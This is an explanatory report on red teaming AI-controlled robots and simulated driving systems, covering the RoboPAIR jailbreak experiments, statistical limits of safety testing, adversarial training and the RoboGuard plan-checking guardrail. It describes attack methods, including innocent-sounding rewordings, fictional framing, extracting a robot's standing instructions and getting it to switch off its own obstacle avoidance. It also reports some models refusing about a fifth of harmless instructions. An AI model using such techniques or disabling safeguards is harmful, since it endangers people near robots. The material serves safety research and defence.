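# Red teaming of AI-controlled robots and simulated self-driving systems: what it finds and whether the findings make systems safer

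## What red teaming means for robots and self-driving systems

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations that make a system fail or do harm, so that its makers can act on what they learn. The term comes from the military, where one team plays the enemy and looks for weak points in a plan (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, *Predictive Red Teaming*, 2025). Makers of large language models later adopted the practice to find biased, harmful or easily misused output.

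Roboticists took up red teaming later still. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, call it "still nascent in robotics". But engineers have long tested aircraft systems and driving software in a similar way, called safety validation. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, describe this as looking for disturbances that cause a system to fail. Engineers usually do this in a simulator because real-world tests can hurt someone.

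### The systems under test

A red team usually targets the policy, the learned program that turns what a robot or vehicle senses into actions. Policies differ considerably in their inputs and outputs, so what an attacker can access also differs.

In one common design, an ordinary language model plans for the robot. Engineers give the model a fixed list of commands, and conventional software carries out the ones it picks. The Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot on sale since July 2023, has a voice mode of this type. It passes the owner's request to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which replies with code assembled from 24 functions (walk, sit down, take a picture and so on), and the robot runs the code. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested the Go2 and the Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot whose planner uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and a partial map of its surroundings.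 The Jackal's planner cannot go around its command list, but a command that is harmless in an empty corridor, such as moving forward one metre, is dangerous when a person is in the way.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is one neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, and it has no such list. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write its policy as π(a | o, l), the probability of each action a given everything the robot has observed so far, o, and the instruction, l. An encoder converts the images into a form that a language model can process, the language model combines them with the instruction, and a decoder produces the motor commands. VLAs learn mostly by imitation. People demonstrate tasks, often by steering the robot remotely, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces their actions. Li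 and colleagues point out that because a VLA contains a language model, it also inherits that model's weaknesses to manipulated text.

Some developers now combine the two designs. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, a reasoning model plans tasks lasting several minutes and directs a VLA that can control a humanoid from feet to fingertips (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026).

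A learned walking controller takes numbers as input, not words. The simpler of the two controllers that Shi, Zhang and colleagues attacked in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) receives 48 numbers: the commanded velocity, the direction of gravity, the motion of the body, the positions and velocities of twelve joints, and the previous target for each joint. It outputs new joint targets, and a standard feedback controller moves the legs towards them. Engineers train such controllers by trial and error in a simulator, with random noise and random pushes. An attacker can push the robot, corrupt its estimate of which way is down, or send it awkward velocity commands, but cannot jailbreak it, because a jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what it was trained to refuse.

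Driving systems in this research are often "end-to-end", meaning that a single network turns sensor data into a planned path. A separate controller then converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The vehicle the system controls is called the ego vehicle. In most published tests, it exists only in a simulator such as CARLA, an open platform that renders streets, traffic and the view from the car's sensors.

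### Scenarios and closed-loop tests

A scenario is a repeatable test situation, such as a table with objects on it or a road layout with traffic. In a closed-loop test, the policy runs in a scenario and the policy's actions change what it senses next.

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for red teaming a robot in a simulated table-top task with a written instruction. The testers leave the instruction unchanged and add one object that the robot could damage or misuse. They run the robot's control policy, record where the gripper went, move the object and run the policy again, for up to ten rounds, until the unsafe event occurs. Formally, they are solving a constrained optimisation problem, in which they choose the starting scene that maximises the expected safety cost while keeping the expected task reward above a threshold δ. The constraint is meant to keep the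 test fair, because testers learn little about the policy from a scene in which the task is impossible. In practice they check only that the task remains possible, which is a weaker condition, and in some of their scenes the robots almost never complete it.

The driving counterpart is Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA, each built around one awkward situation. At every step the simulator moves the car being tested, lets the surrounding traffic respond and renders a new view. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) contrasts this with open-loop testing, which replays a recording of an expert driver and measures how closely the network's plan matches the expert's driving. If the network would have drifted towards the kerb, an open-loop test never shows it the view from there, so its errors cannot compound.

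Many tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop. NAVSIM's first version takes one plan from the network and simulates it for a few seconds in a scene that does not react; *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes it as open-loop for that reason. *DriveE2E* (2025) renders new views for the ego vehicle, but the other cars follow recorded paths regardless of what it does. A collision can therefore mean that a recorded car drove into the ego vehicle when a human driver would have braked.

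### Three activities that share the name

Some red teams play a malicious person and test what someone could deliberately make the robot do. They can use any input, however strange, because the imagined attacker chooses it. Jailbreaking experiments are this kind of red teaming. Sinha and colleagues classify the behavior these teams imitate as misuse, which they say ranges from a curious owner testing limits to someone using the robot as a weapon.

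Other teams look for ordinary conditions that make the system fail, without involving an attacker. Majumdar and colleagues studied a robot arm that picks up and places objects. It succeeded about 65% of the time in familiar conditions, but only about 10% of the time when the table height changed. Having a person stand closer than in training made little difference. Google DeepMind (2026) uses "red-teaming" in much this sense for a version of its robot model that runs on the robot itself. Its "safety evaluations and red-teaming" tracked collision rates, motion quality and robustness to unfamiliar conditions, among other things.

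The term "adversary" can mislead, because researchers often use it for the search program even when the program simulates accidents rather than an attacker. In work by Shi and colleagues, the adversary pushes a walking robot to imitate bumps and heavy loads. They limit the force to match those conditions because, they note, 10,000 newtons would certainly knock over a 50-kilogram robot but reveal nothing useful.

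Red teaming can also mean looking for software faults. In an introduction to safety validation, Stanford AI Lab says that testing uncovers problems such as coding errors, missing requirements, and unexpected behaviour when parts that work well alone interact. Security researchers also look for weaknesses that an intruder could exploit, such as an unprotected link between the robot and the remote computer that runs its model.

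Test software can also have faults. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller often discards the network's steering and aims the car at the next point on the route, in more than half of all frames in some scenarios. When they switched this override off on a ten-route subset, the driving score of one well-known network, UniAD, fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and its success rate fell from 30% to zero. Another network, VAD, hardly changed. A dummy driver that ignored its sensors had scored 48.57 with the default controller. A red team using that benchmark could have missed most of UniAD's steering failures.

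The distinction matters most for repair. A programmer who finds a coding error can usually identify the lines responsible and change them. A learned policy has no line of code that makes it fail when the table is lower, so the usual remedy is more training, whose effects nobody can predict just by inspecting the policy. The distinction also affects how much a failure's frequency matters. A failure caused by unusual lighting matters in proportion to how often robots encounter that lighting, whereas one caused by a rare sequence of words matters as soon as one hostile person knows the words.

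### What the tester can get at

Robey and colleagues distinguish three levels of access and attacked one system at each:

- Full access ("white box"): the tester has everything, including the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. Their example is Dolphins, a driving model from NVIDIA that anyone can download.
- Partial access ("gray box"): the tester has some of the system. With the Jackal they could use the language model and knew its standing instructions and the robot's architecture, but had no control over the lower-level software that moves it.
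- Query-only access ("black box"): the tester can only send inputs and watch. The Go2 accepts voice commands and discloses nothing else by design.

These labels describe the access a tester has at the start. The team got the Go2 to reveal its standing instructions anyway, and could then develop attacks offline before trying them on the robot.

Test methods that use a system's internal design can justify more confidence in a result, according to Stanford AI Lab, but they do not scale to the large networks in current use. Methods that only query the system do scale, and they suit a company that wants outside testing without handing over its product. In one test of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the search program could not read the state of the simulator and controlled the simulator only through the seed of a random number generator.

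Testers' access to the policy is also separate from their control over the robot's surroundings. RedVLA does not need the policy's weights, but its testers can put an object anywhere on the simulated table. Shi and colleagues could apply precisely timed forces to the robot in simulation but not in the laboratory, so they left pushes out of their trials on the real robot.

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted, so its meaning depends on what counts as an attempt. Robey and colleagues count attempts to talk a robot into a harmful act, while Zhang and colleagues count runs in scenes that a search has already adjusted to cause failures. A 90% rate would mean something different in each study, and neither rate would measure how often the robot fails in normal use.

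### The claim and its five links

In October 2024 the University of Pennsylvania announced that RoboPAIR, its team's automated jailbreaking method, had a 100% success rate on all three systems. *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots to Increase Safety* (Wojcik, 2024) quotes Alexander Robey, the jailbreaking paper's first author, as saying that "systems become safer when you find their weaknesses", which he said is true of both cybersecurity and AI safety. Once weaknesses are identified, he said, "you can test and even train these systems to avoid them".

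The first statement is that systems become safer, while the second is only that testing and training become possible. The paper credits published attacks on chatbots with leading to stronger defences, but it also says that these defences are often specific to one attack and do not yet hold up well against new classes of attack.

Robey later put less weight on training alone. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) call for layered safeguards that account for the robot's surroundings. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) lists the layers: explicit rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information.

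For a discovered weakness to end in a safer robot by way of a repair, five things have to hold.

1. The red team finds the failure. Whatever the search misses, nobody can repair on purpose.

2. The failure is real outside the test. Behaviour in a simulator and behaviour in the physical world differ, a difference that engineers call the sim-to-real gap, and some tests stop well short of the physical world. The university's announcement describes Dolphins as a "self-driving simulator", but the experiment gave a language model short recorded clips and judged the driving plans it wrote. No car moved, not even a simulated one.

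3. Someone repairs it. That may mean fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, or adversarial training, which uses inputs or scenarios chosen to make the current model fail. It may mean a guardrail, a separate check that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the robot runs. The Pennsylvania team told the manufacturers what it had found before publishing. Disclosure of that kind makes a repair possible and leaves the work to be done. Operators do have a cheaper option, which Majumdar and colleagues call targeted deployment: keep the robot out of the conditions in which it fails.

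4. The repair survives a re-attack, meaning a new search against the repaired system and not a rerun of the old tests. Shi and colleagues built a small demonstration. They let an adversary push a simulated walking robot sideways in one direction only, until it learned to topple the robot, and then fine-tuned the controller on those pushes. A new adversary, free to push from either side, brought the robot down again, mostly from the side that the first had not been allowed to use. They arranged the gap deliberately, so the result does not show how often real repairs leave one. It does show why passing the old test settles so little.

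5. The repair does not cause other failures. Fine-tuning can bring forgetting, a loss of performance on ordinary tasks that the robot used to manage. It can also make a robot too cautious to be useful, which Shi and colleagues warn will happen if attacks make up too large a share of the training.

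## What a search for failures can establish in principle

Testers can look for a failure in a robot or driving system, estimate how often failures occur, or try to prove that none can occur. Corso and colleagues call finding a failure falsification. A single counterexample refutes the claim that the system always behaves safely. Estimation gives a rate, such as one collision in 10,000 trips. A proof, or formal verification, has to cover every situation the system could encounter. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups the methods similarly, with falsification and estimation under sampling and the formal methods after them.

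A search for failures depends on an exact definition of failure. In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A program can check that rule at every step of a simulation. Someone has to turn a requirement like "the robot must not harm anyone" into a list of such rules before a program can test it.

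Engineers mostly cannot prove properties of the large networks that red teams study, though Corso and colleagues say that they can prove some properties of small ones. Better proof methods would not remove another limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that the real product may differ from the description. For example, a proof does not cover glare on a camera lens if the description leaves it out.

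### Failure probability

Let x stand for a scenario, including everything in it that can vary, such as the weather and the movements of other people. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting that scenario in use, and let F(x) be 1 if the policy fails in it and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

P = Σ p(x) · F(x),

summed over all scenarios. In other words, it is the share of scenarios that end in failure when testers draw them as often as they occur in use.

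The same policy can have different failure probabilities in a warehouse and a kitchen because p differs between them. Someone has to estimate p from recorded data or expert judgement, and an error in p produces an error in P.

A deliberate attack has no natural p, because the attacker chooses x. Jailbreaking experiments are therefore falsification, and their attack success rates do not estimate P.

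### What runs without a failure are worth

Suppose testers draw n scenarios independently from p and the policy passes them all. The probability of that result is (1 − P)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of P at which a clean record would happen by luck only 5% of the time, so

(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − P) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small P, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, so P is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

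After 300 clean runs, the policy could still fail as often as once in 100. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean runs. If a driving system completed all 220 Bench2Drive routes, the bound would be about one failure in 73 routes, and it would apply only to routes of the same difficult kind, because the 220 are not a random sample of ordinary traffic.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another method. They found that someone with no prior belief about a program's failure rate, after watching it run for t hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. The usual requirement for civil transport aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. An observer would need to watch a program run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

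The rule also assumes that the policy stays the same throughout. Retraining produces a different policy, so the count of clean runs restarts from zero unless the engineers have another reason to think the new policy is no worse.

### Searching where failures are likely

Random runs find rare failures slowly. If a policy fails once in 10,000 scenarios, testers need 10,000 runs on average for each failure they see. A targeted search finds failures sooner by concentrating on scenarios that look dangerous, but the share of its runs that fail is no longer an estimate of P.

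Suppose one trip in 1,000 is on ice, and a driving policy crashes on one in ten icy trips and never otherwise. Its true failure probability is one in 10,000 per trip. A tester runs 1,000 simulated trips, half of them icy, and sees about 50 crashes. The raw crash rate is 5%, which is 500 times the true probability.

Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each result. If testers draw scenarios from a distribution q instead of p, they multiply each failure by p(x)/q(x) and then take the average over all N runs:

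estimated P = (1/N) · Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

In the example, ice has probability 0.001 in real use and 0.5 in the test, so each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Fifty crashes at that weight, divided by 1,000 runs, give an estimated crash probability of one in 10,000. The method works in general because the chance of drawing x in the test is q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the weight and leaves Σ p(x) · F(x), the definition of P.

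The correction needs both p and q. Moss, Gupta and colleagues note in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2021) that many simulators do not give testers direct access to the probabilities of the disturbances they generate. Many searches also have no usable q, because they adjust the last scenario to make the next one worse. The failures such a search finds are real failures of the simulated system, but nobody can convert their number into a failure rate.

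Reweighting also cannot recover a failure that the search had no chance of sampling. If q(x) is zero for fog, the estimate omits crashes in fog. If q(x) is tiny but not zero, the estimate is usually too low until the search samples a foggy crash, whose enormous weight makes the estimate jump.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) limits the importance weights by mixing in ordinary samples. If a fraction α of the runs come from the targeted distribution and the rest from the ordinary distribution p, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when half the runs are targeted.

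They tried this on a simple simulation of a car braking behind another. They first worked out which starting positions were safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated braking at only 3, so some of the supposedly safe positions led to collisions. With weighted samples, the gap between the upper bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs. With ordinary random runs, it shrank at a rate closer to 1/√N, so halving the gap took about four times as many runs. This was an easy case, with two vehicles and a dangerous region that a program could map in advance. A policy that works from camera images has far more ways to fail.

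The 3/n rule does not apply to weighted results, because they are no longer simple passes and failures. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement that accounts for the size of the weights. When half the runs are targeted and no run fails, it gives a 95% bound of about 17/N, several times looser than 3/N. Targeting therefore helps when it finds failures, but when it finds none, random runs would have supported a stronger claim.

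### Training against the worst case

So far the policy has stayed fixed. Adversarial training puts the search and the repair into one objective:

min over θ of [ max over x in X of L(θ, x) ].

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, X for the set of scenarios the adversary may use, and L for the loss, which is higher when the policy does worse. The inner part is the red team's search for the scenario in which the current policy does worst. The outer part is the repair, which changes the policy so that its worst scenario is less bad. In practice, engineers alternate between searching for damaging scenarios and training the policy on them.

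Ordinary training minimises the average loss over p. The min-max objective ignores p. That suits an attacker who can choose any scenario, but it can give odd results for accidents. Suppose policy A performs perfectly except in one scenario in a billion, where its loss is 1, and policy B has a loss of 0.5 everywhere. The min-max objective ranks B higher because its worst loss is smaller, though hardly anyone would want B. Engineers deal with this by restricting X to plausible scenarios, as Shi and colleagues did when they capped the force of their pushes, or by mixing attacks with ordinary training. Even then, theorists have shown that adversarial training can introduce errors of its own.

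Some failures also give no information about how to improve a policy. If a scenario begins with a pedestrian stepping out two metres in front of a car at 50 km/h, the car will hit the pedestrian whatever the policy does, so the loss is the same for every θ. An adversary that only maximises loss will find such scenarios, and once it has found one, the objective no longer distinguishes a good policy from a bad one. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) assumes that no driving system can avoid every accident.

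Training needs solvable failures, meaning scenarios where the policy fails but some available behaviour would have succeeded. A search can favour them by scoring each scenario by regret, which is the policy's loss minus the loss of the best available behaviour. An unavoidable crash then scores zero, however severe it is.

Regret is harder to measure than loss because it requires knowing what the best behaviour would have achieved. A planning program with access to the whole simulation might avoid a cyclist hidden behind a lorry, but a policy that sees only through the car's cameras could not have known the cyclist was there. Whether a collision was avoidable also depends on when the scenario starts. If the pedestrian scenario had begun ten seconds earlier, the policy could have slowed down beside the parked cars and avoided the collision.

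Unsolvable failures still count towards P. They can be a reason to lower the speed limit or add a sensor, even though they are useless as training examples.

### Many copies of one failure

Suppose a walking robot falls when someone pushes it from the left with a force of 100 newtons just as its right foot leaves the ground. It also falls if the force is 101 newtons or the push comes a hundredth of a second later. A search that maximises failure tends to keep testing such similar scenarios, because they all score well and most others score badly. A learned adversary tends to do the same, because its training rewards each fall and trying something new usually lowers its reward.

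A search can report hundreds of failures that share one cause. These count as a single failure mode when repairing the system, and retraining on all of them mostly teaches it the same thing. The number of failures is also a poor guide to how many other modes remain.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the most severe one, which makes the results more realistic but not necessarily more varied. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* describes a method meant to sample failures in proportion to their probability, so that common modes appear often and rare ones occasionally. In its simulated junction tests, making all disturbances equally likely also produced more crashes than random sampling, but those crashes depended on very improbable driving by the other cars. Quality diversity search keeps the worst failure found in each of many categories, however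 common or rare the category is.

Testers can also measure how much of the scenario space they have covered. Corso and colleagues describe one measure, dispersion, as the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test, which is roughly the size of the biggest gap. Dispersion is hard to compute when scenarios vary in many ways at once, and even a small gap can contain a failure mode.

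### When a repair makes the system worse

Finding more failures does not always mean removing more risk. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, analysed this for ordinary software. In their model a program has several failure modes. Mode i occurs in real use with probability qᵢ, and a single test finds it with probability dᵢ. If programmers remove every mode that testing finds, the expected failure probability after T independent tests is

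Σ qᵢ · (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ.

Tests drawn from real use have dᵢ equal to qᵢ, so they tend to find the most common modes first. Targeted tests do better if they raise dᵢ for modes that matter. If they raise it only for modes that almost never occur in use, testers find and fix many failures but barely change P. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

In one numerical example, a program has one large failure mode and 19 small ones, with a total failure probability of 0.0029. Targeted tests are good at finding the large mode but rarely find the small ones. After 400 tests, they leave a failure probability of 0.00226, compared with 0.00250 for tests drawn from real use. The two methods are equally effective at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the failure probability is 0.0007 with tests drawn from real use, versus 0.0019 with targeted tests.

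The model assumes that a repair never adds a failure. This is optimistic for software, and more so for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations very different from the examples used. Suppose a policy has ten failure modes, each with probability 1 in 100,000. A red team finds two of them and retraining removes both, which lowers the total from 10 to 8 in 100,000. But if retraining also creates a new mode with probability 3 in 100,000, the total rises to 11 in 100,000, and the system is worse than before even though it passes every test the red team reported. The repair would have reduced the total only if the new mode's probability had been below 2 in 100,000.

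A modest set of random tests would probably not reveal the problem. The chance that the new failure mode will appear in 1,000 random runs is about 3%, and both versions would most likely finish with no failures.

The two versions can be told apart only if their failure counts differ by more than chance would explain. Counts of rare events vary by roughly the square root of their expected size. In 8 million runs of each version, the original fails about 800 times and the retrained one about 880. The difference is 80, and its standard deviation is √(800 + 880), or about 41. That puts the expected difference near the usual threshold for 95% confidence, which is about two standard deviations, so the comparison would miss the change about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 16 million runs of each version.

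Running both versions on the same scenarios reduces the number of scenarios needed, because the failures they share cancel out. If retraining leaves the other eight modes unchanged, about 1.9 million scenarios are enough to reach the same threshold. Larger differences also take fewer runs to detect. Distinguishing the retrained policy, which fails in 11 of every 100,000 runs, from one with a harmless repair, which fails in 8, takes about 800,000 separate runs of each.

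Littlewood and Strigini put no upper limit on the damage a bad repair can do. They thought the only way to become confident that a repair had added no fault was to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. A targeted re-attack could find the new failure mode in far fewer runs, especially as it is three times as common as any of the old ones. But the engineers do not know where retraining introduced it, and a search that starts from the two old failures may never find it.

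## Experiments on robots steered by language models

In 2024 Robey and colleagues tested whether the training that makes chatbots refuse harmful requests also protects robots that get their plans from a language model. They chose seven harmful actions for each of three systems. The Clearpath Jackal and the Unitree Go2 robots were tested on the same seven, which included blocking an emergency exit, entering a keep-out zone, secretly watching people and running into someone. The actions for Dolphins, a driving model, ranged from ignoring a stop sign to steering off a bridge.

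The team tried each action five times with each prompting method, for a total of 35 trials per method on each system. In RoboPAIR, their automated attack, one language model writes requests and revises them for up to ten rounds while other models score the replies. Two human experts also checked the results. The table gives the number of successful trials out of 35.

| Way of asking | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
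|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Simple rewording | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Fixed template around the request | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR, an automated attack made for chatbots | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

All five direct requests that worked on Dolphins concerned the stop sign.

PAIR did badly because it tended to draw out stories or information instead of commands, and the robot often could not run the commands PAIR did get. A red team using only PAIR would have reported an attack success rate of 14% on the Jackal, where a better search reached 100%. A low rate can therefore mean either that the robot is robust or that the attack is weak.

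The perfect scores cover only seven actions per system, which the researchers chose, and five repeats of one action are closer to one test than to five. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how the systems would handle other actions.

### What each system physically did

In the Dolphins trials, the model only wrote plans about seven recorded clips from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. *Dolphins* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes the model as a conversational driving assistant that takes video, written instructions and past control signals and answers in text. Choi, in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, calls it a simulator and writes that the researchers could manipulate self-driving systems into colliding with pedestrians. But the trials did not test whether a car would have followed the plans.

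Some of the plans also described less dangerous behavior than their labels did. The published plan for entering a construction zone was to turn left, speed up and stay there. The plan for running a red light had the driver cross the junction safely.

In the published examples, the Jackal's plans sent it driving to an exit, into a construction zone and towards a person. Its planner had commands for moving, mapping and inspecting, but none for pushing or gripping. When the team asked it to topple a shelf, the robot drove up to the shelf, inspected it and found it unstable, but could only say that it would push the shelf over. The bomb trial ended with the robot recommending where to put a bomb.

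The Go2 trials had the strictest standard, because an attack counted as a success only if the robot physically performed the requested action. The robot walked forward and sat down, or lay down and took pictures. In one transcript about blocking an emergency exit, the robot's code made it nod, walk two metres, stop and offer to shake hands.

The team also got the Go2 to switch off its own obstacle avoidance, after which it would walk into whatever was in front of it. The obvious repair is to remove that switch from the commands the language model can use, because a safety function gives no protection against a jailbroken planner that can turn it off.

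Robey and colleagues had physical access to both robots, and they note that an attacker would need the same access. They did not expect publication to lead to imminent catastrophe.

### Harm that depends on the surroundings

The simple rewordings worked almost as well as RoboPAIR. In these prompts, the researchers asked for an ordinary movement and left out the circumstances that made it harmful. Robey and colleagues therefore question whether automated attacks are necessary, and conclude that robots of this kind are "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs".

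They argue that training a model to refuse certain kinds of language does not teach it to tell when a robot's movement is harmful. Instructions for building a bomb are harmful wherever someone reads them, so a chatbot can learn to recognise them from the words. But a robot told to walk a metre and sit down delivers a bomb if it has one on its back and is otherwise harmless, and the command is the same in both cases.

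The language model carried out harmless-sounding requests even though their harmful purpose had come up earlier in the same conversation. Without that context, it would be fair to object that some of the successful attacks in the table did not show a failure, since the robot may have had no information that the request was harmful. The trials support the claim that refusals depended more on wording than on consequences, but they are weaker evidence about what a robot would do if its cameras clearly showed a person about to get hurt.

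An earlier study found similar problems without any attack. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) examined language models' written answers to requests that a robot's user might make. The models accepted some dangerous, violent and unlawful instructions, including taking away people's mobility aids. Moving a walking stick can be a routine household job, but it is harmful if the owner needs the stick to stand up.

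Azeem and colleagues also use a stricter rule, under which a system that fails a safety assessment is unsafe to deploy until someone has found and dealt with the causes. A failed assessment makes people safer right away only if it keeps the robot out of use.

### A guardrail that checks the plan

If harm depends on the surroundings, a filter that checks only the request will miss much of it. Robey and colleagues called for filters that take the robot's environment into account. Five months later, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, presented one called RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans while it runs. Robey had told Choi that strong defences can only come from identifying the strongest attacks. RoboGuard did come after the attacks, and the team tested it on the seven harmful actions from the earlier study.

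An engineer first gives RoboGuard the robot's list of commands and some safety rules in plain English. The main experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and stay out of hazardous areas. While the robot operates, a second language model reads the rules together with the robot's current map and turns them into constraints on the commands. If the map shows a person in region 5, one constraint might be

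G ¬goto(region 5),

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go there. The complete specification joins the constraints from all n rules,

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ,

and a plan has to satisfy every one of them. A conventional program steps through the planner's proposed commands and blocks the plan if it breaks the specification.

The second language model never receives the user's request, so an attacker's words can change the plan but cannot directly change the constraints.

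Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final check never passes a plan that violates φ_safe. They do not prove that φ_safe is the right specification, and the failures they saw came from errors in it. In some trials, for example, to get the specification right the second model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Littlewood and Strigini described this limit for proofs in general, since the guarantee covers the formal description and not the robot's actual surroundings.

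For the main test, the team wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests and ran them all in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for 210 trials per attack. Under the RoboPAIR attack, the planner produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The robot completed all the harmless tasks either way.

They then tested the system on a real Jackal robot. All 35 RoboPAIR attacks succeeded without the guardrail and none succeeded with it. In one trial, the planner's instructions were to find a person and drive into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard generated a new constraint and stopped the approach.

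These results are good, but the samples are small. Even if the 35 attacks were independent random draws, a guardrail that misses about 8% of attacks could still stop all 35. The physical trials included ten harmless tasks, too few to rule out that the guardrail wrongly blocks one harmless task in four.

### A repair outside the model

RoboGuard keeps harmful plans from reaching the motors without changing the planner's weights, so the planner still writes them as readily as before. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) traces this approach to an older engineering practice of rarely trusting a learned controller unconditionally in a safety-critical robot.

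Robot makers have practical reasons to use a separate guardrail rather than fine-tune the language model. Most use a model that belongs to another company, and Robey and colleagues doubt that these makers have the means to fine-tune one for each robot. A guardrail also can't make the planner forget what it has learned, and engineers can change its rules without training. For a simulated disaster, Ravichandran and colleagues removed RoboGuard's privacy rule, because the robot had to look for victims, and added one to keep the robot out of first responders' way. Attack success fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

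RoboGuard leaves the planner's original weakness in place, so anyone who runs the planner without the guardrail gets the old behaviour back. The old behaviour can also return if the map is wrong, because RoboGuard can't write a constraint about a person the robot's sensors missed. Robey told Penn Engineering that robots could once simply shut down at predefined limits, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks. A guardrail that has to interpret each new scene can fail if it interprets one wrongly.

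The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists other defences, including some that add safety instructions to the planner's prompt and one that steers the model's internal representations towards safe concepts.

### Attacks by people who knew about the guardrail

The 2.3% figure comes from attacks that the team had prepared against the unguarded planner. Ravichandran and colleagues also attacked the guarded robot again, giving RoboPAIR more information each time. The attacks succeeded in 2.5% of trials when RoboPAIR was told only whether RoboGuard had blocked a plan, and in 2.9% when it was also given the map. The rate was 3.8% when it was given the constraints and the reasoning behind them instead of the map, and 5.2% when it was given all of this information.

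That is a rise from about 5 successes in 210 to about 11. The guardrail held up well, though the paper acknowledges that a strong adaptive attacker might still get through. The attacker in its tests ran for only five rounds and could only send text. It could not put false information on the map, which the paper names as a weakness.

RoboGuard's performance also depended on whether the second language model reasoned step by step before writing its constraints. In the simulated office building, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time with this reasoning and 12.8% without it, so skipping it to save time would make the guardrail much weaker.

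### Tests by other researchers

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and two defences on 590 still images. Each image came with one harmful and one harmless instruction, and the model had to answer "okay" or "deny". No robot moved, and the undefended models did not have to write a plan.

Without any attack, five models on average refused between 88% and 98% of the harmful instructions and accepted between 95% and 99% of the harmless ones. On the image set that covered the study's 18 harm categories evenly, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 19% of harmless instructions and GPT-5.4 Mini refused 20%.

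The researchers then attacked one model, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview. RoboPAIR succeeded 17% to 81% of the time, depending on the image set. The other three attacks came from an earlier project, BadRobot. The most effective of these reworded the harmful instruction to sound innocent, and it succeeded at least 94% of the time on four of the six image sets. This agrees with the 2024 result for simple rewordings, and here the model received a picture of the scene.

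One of the two defences was a standing reminder that the robot is in the real world and not in a game or a film. It reduced the success rate of attacks that invent a fictional setting from 47% to 29% on one image set and from 43% to 19% on another. It did not help against innocent-sounding rewrites, since these do not pretend to be fiction. Their success rate rose from 96% to 100% on the first set and from 99% to 100% on the second.

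The other defence, RoboGuard, cut RoboPAIR's success from 81% to 31% on the evenly balanced set, but it stopped none of the innocent-sounding rewrites on any set. Yeke and colleagues found that words such as "violently" could disappear when the system turned an instruction into a list of robot commands. The guardrail then checked a plan to pick up an object and put it down that didn't specify how much force to use.

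The scoring makes RoboGuard difficult to compare with the reminder. An attack on RoboGuard counted as successful only if the undefended model had accepted the same instruction, so RoboGuard could not score worse than no defence. RoboGuard also accepted 100% of harmless instructions on every set, while the undefended model accepted between 89% and 98%. A filter placed after a model cannot let through more instructions than the model accepts, so the 100% probably measures the guardrail alone and not the whole system. The reminder did not consistently increase refusals of harmless tasks, although it raised them from about 7% to 10% on the balanced set.

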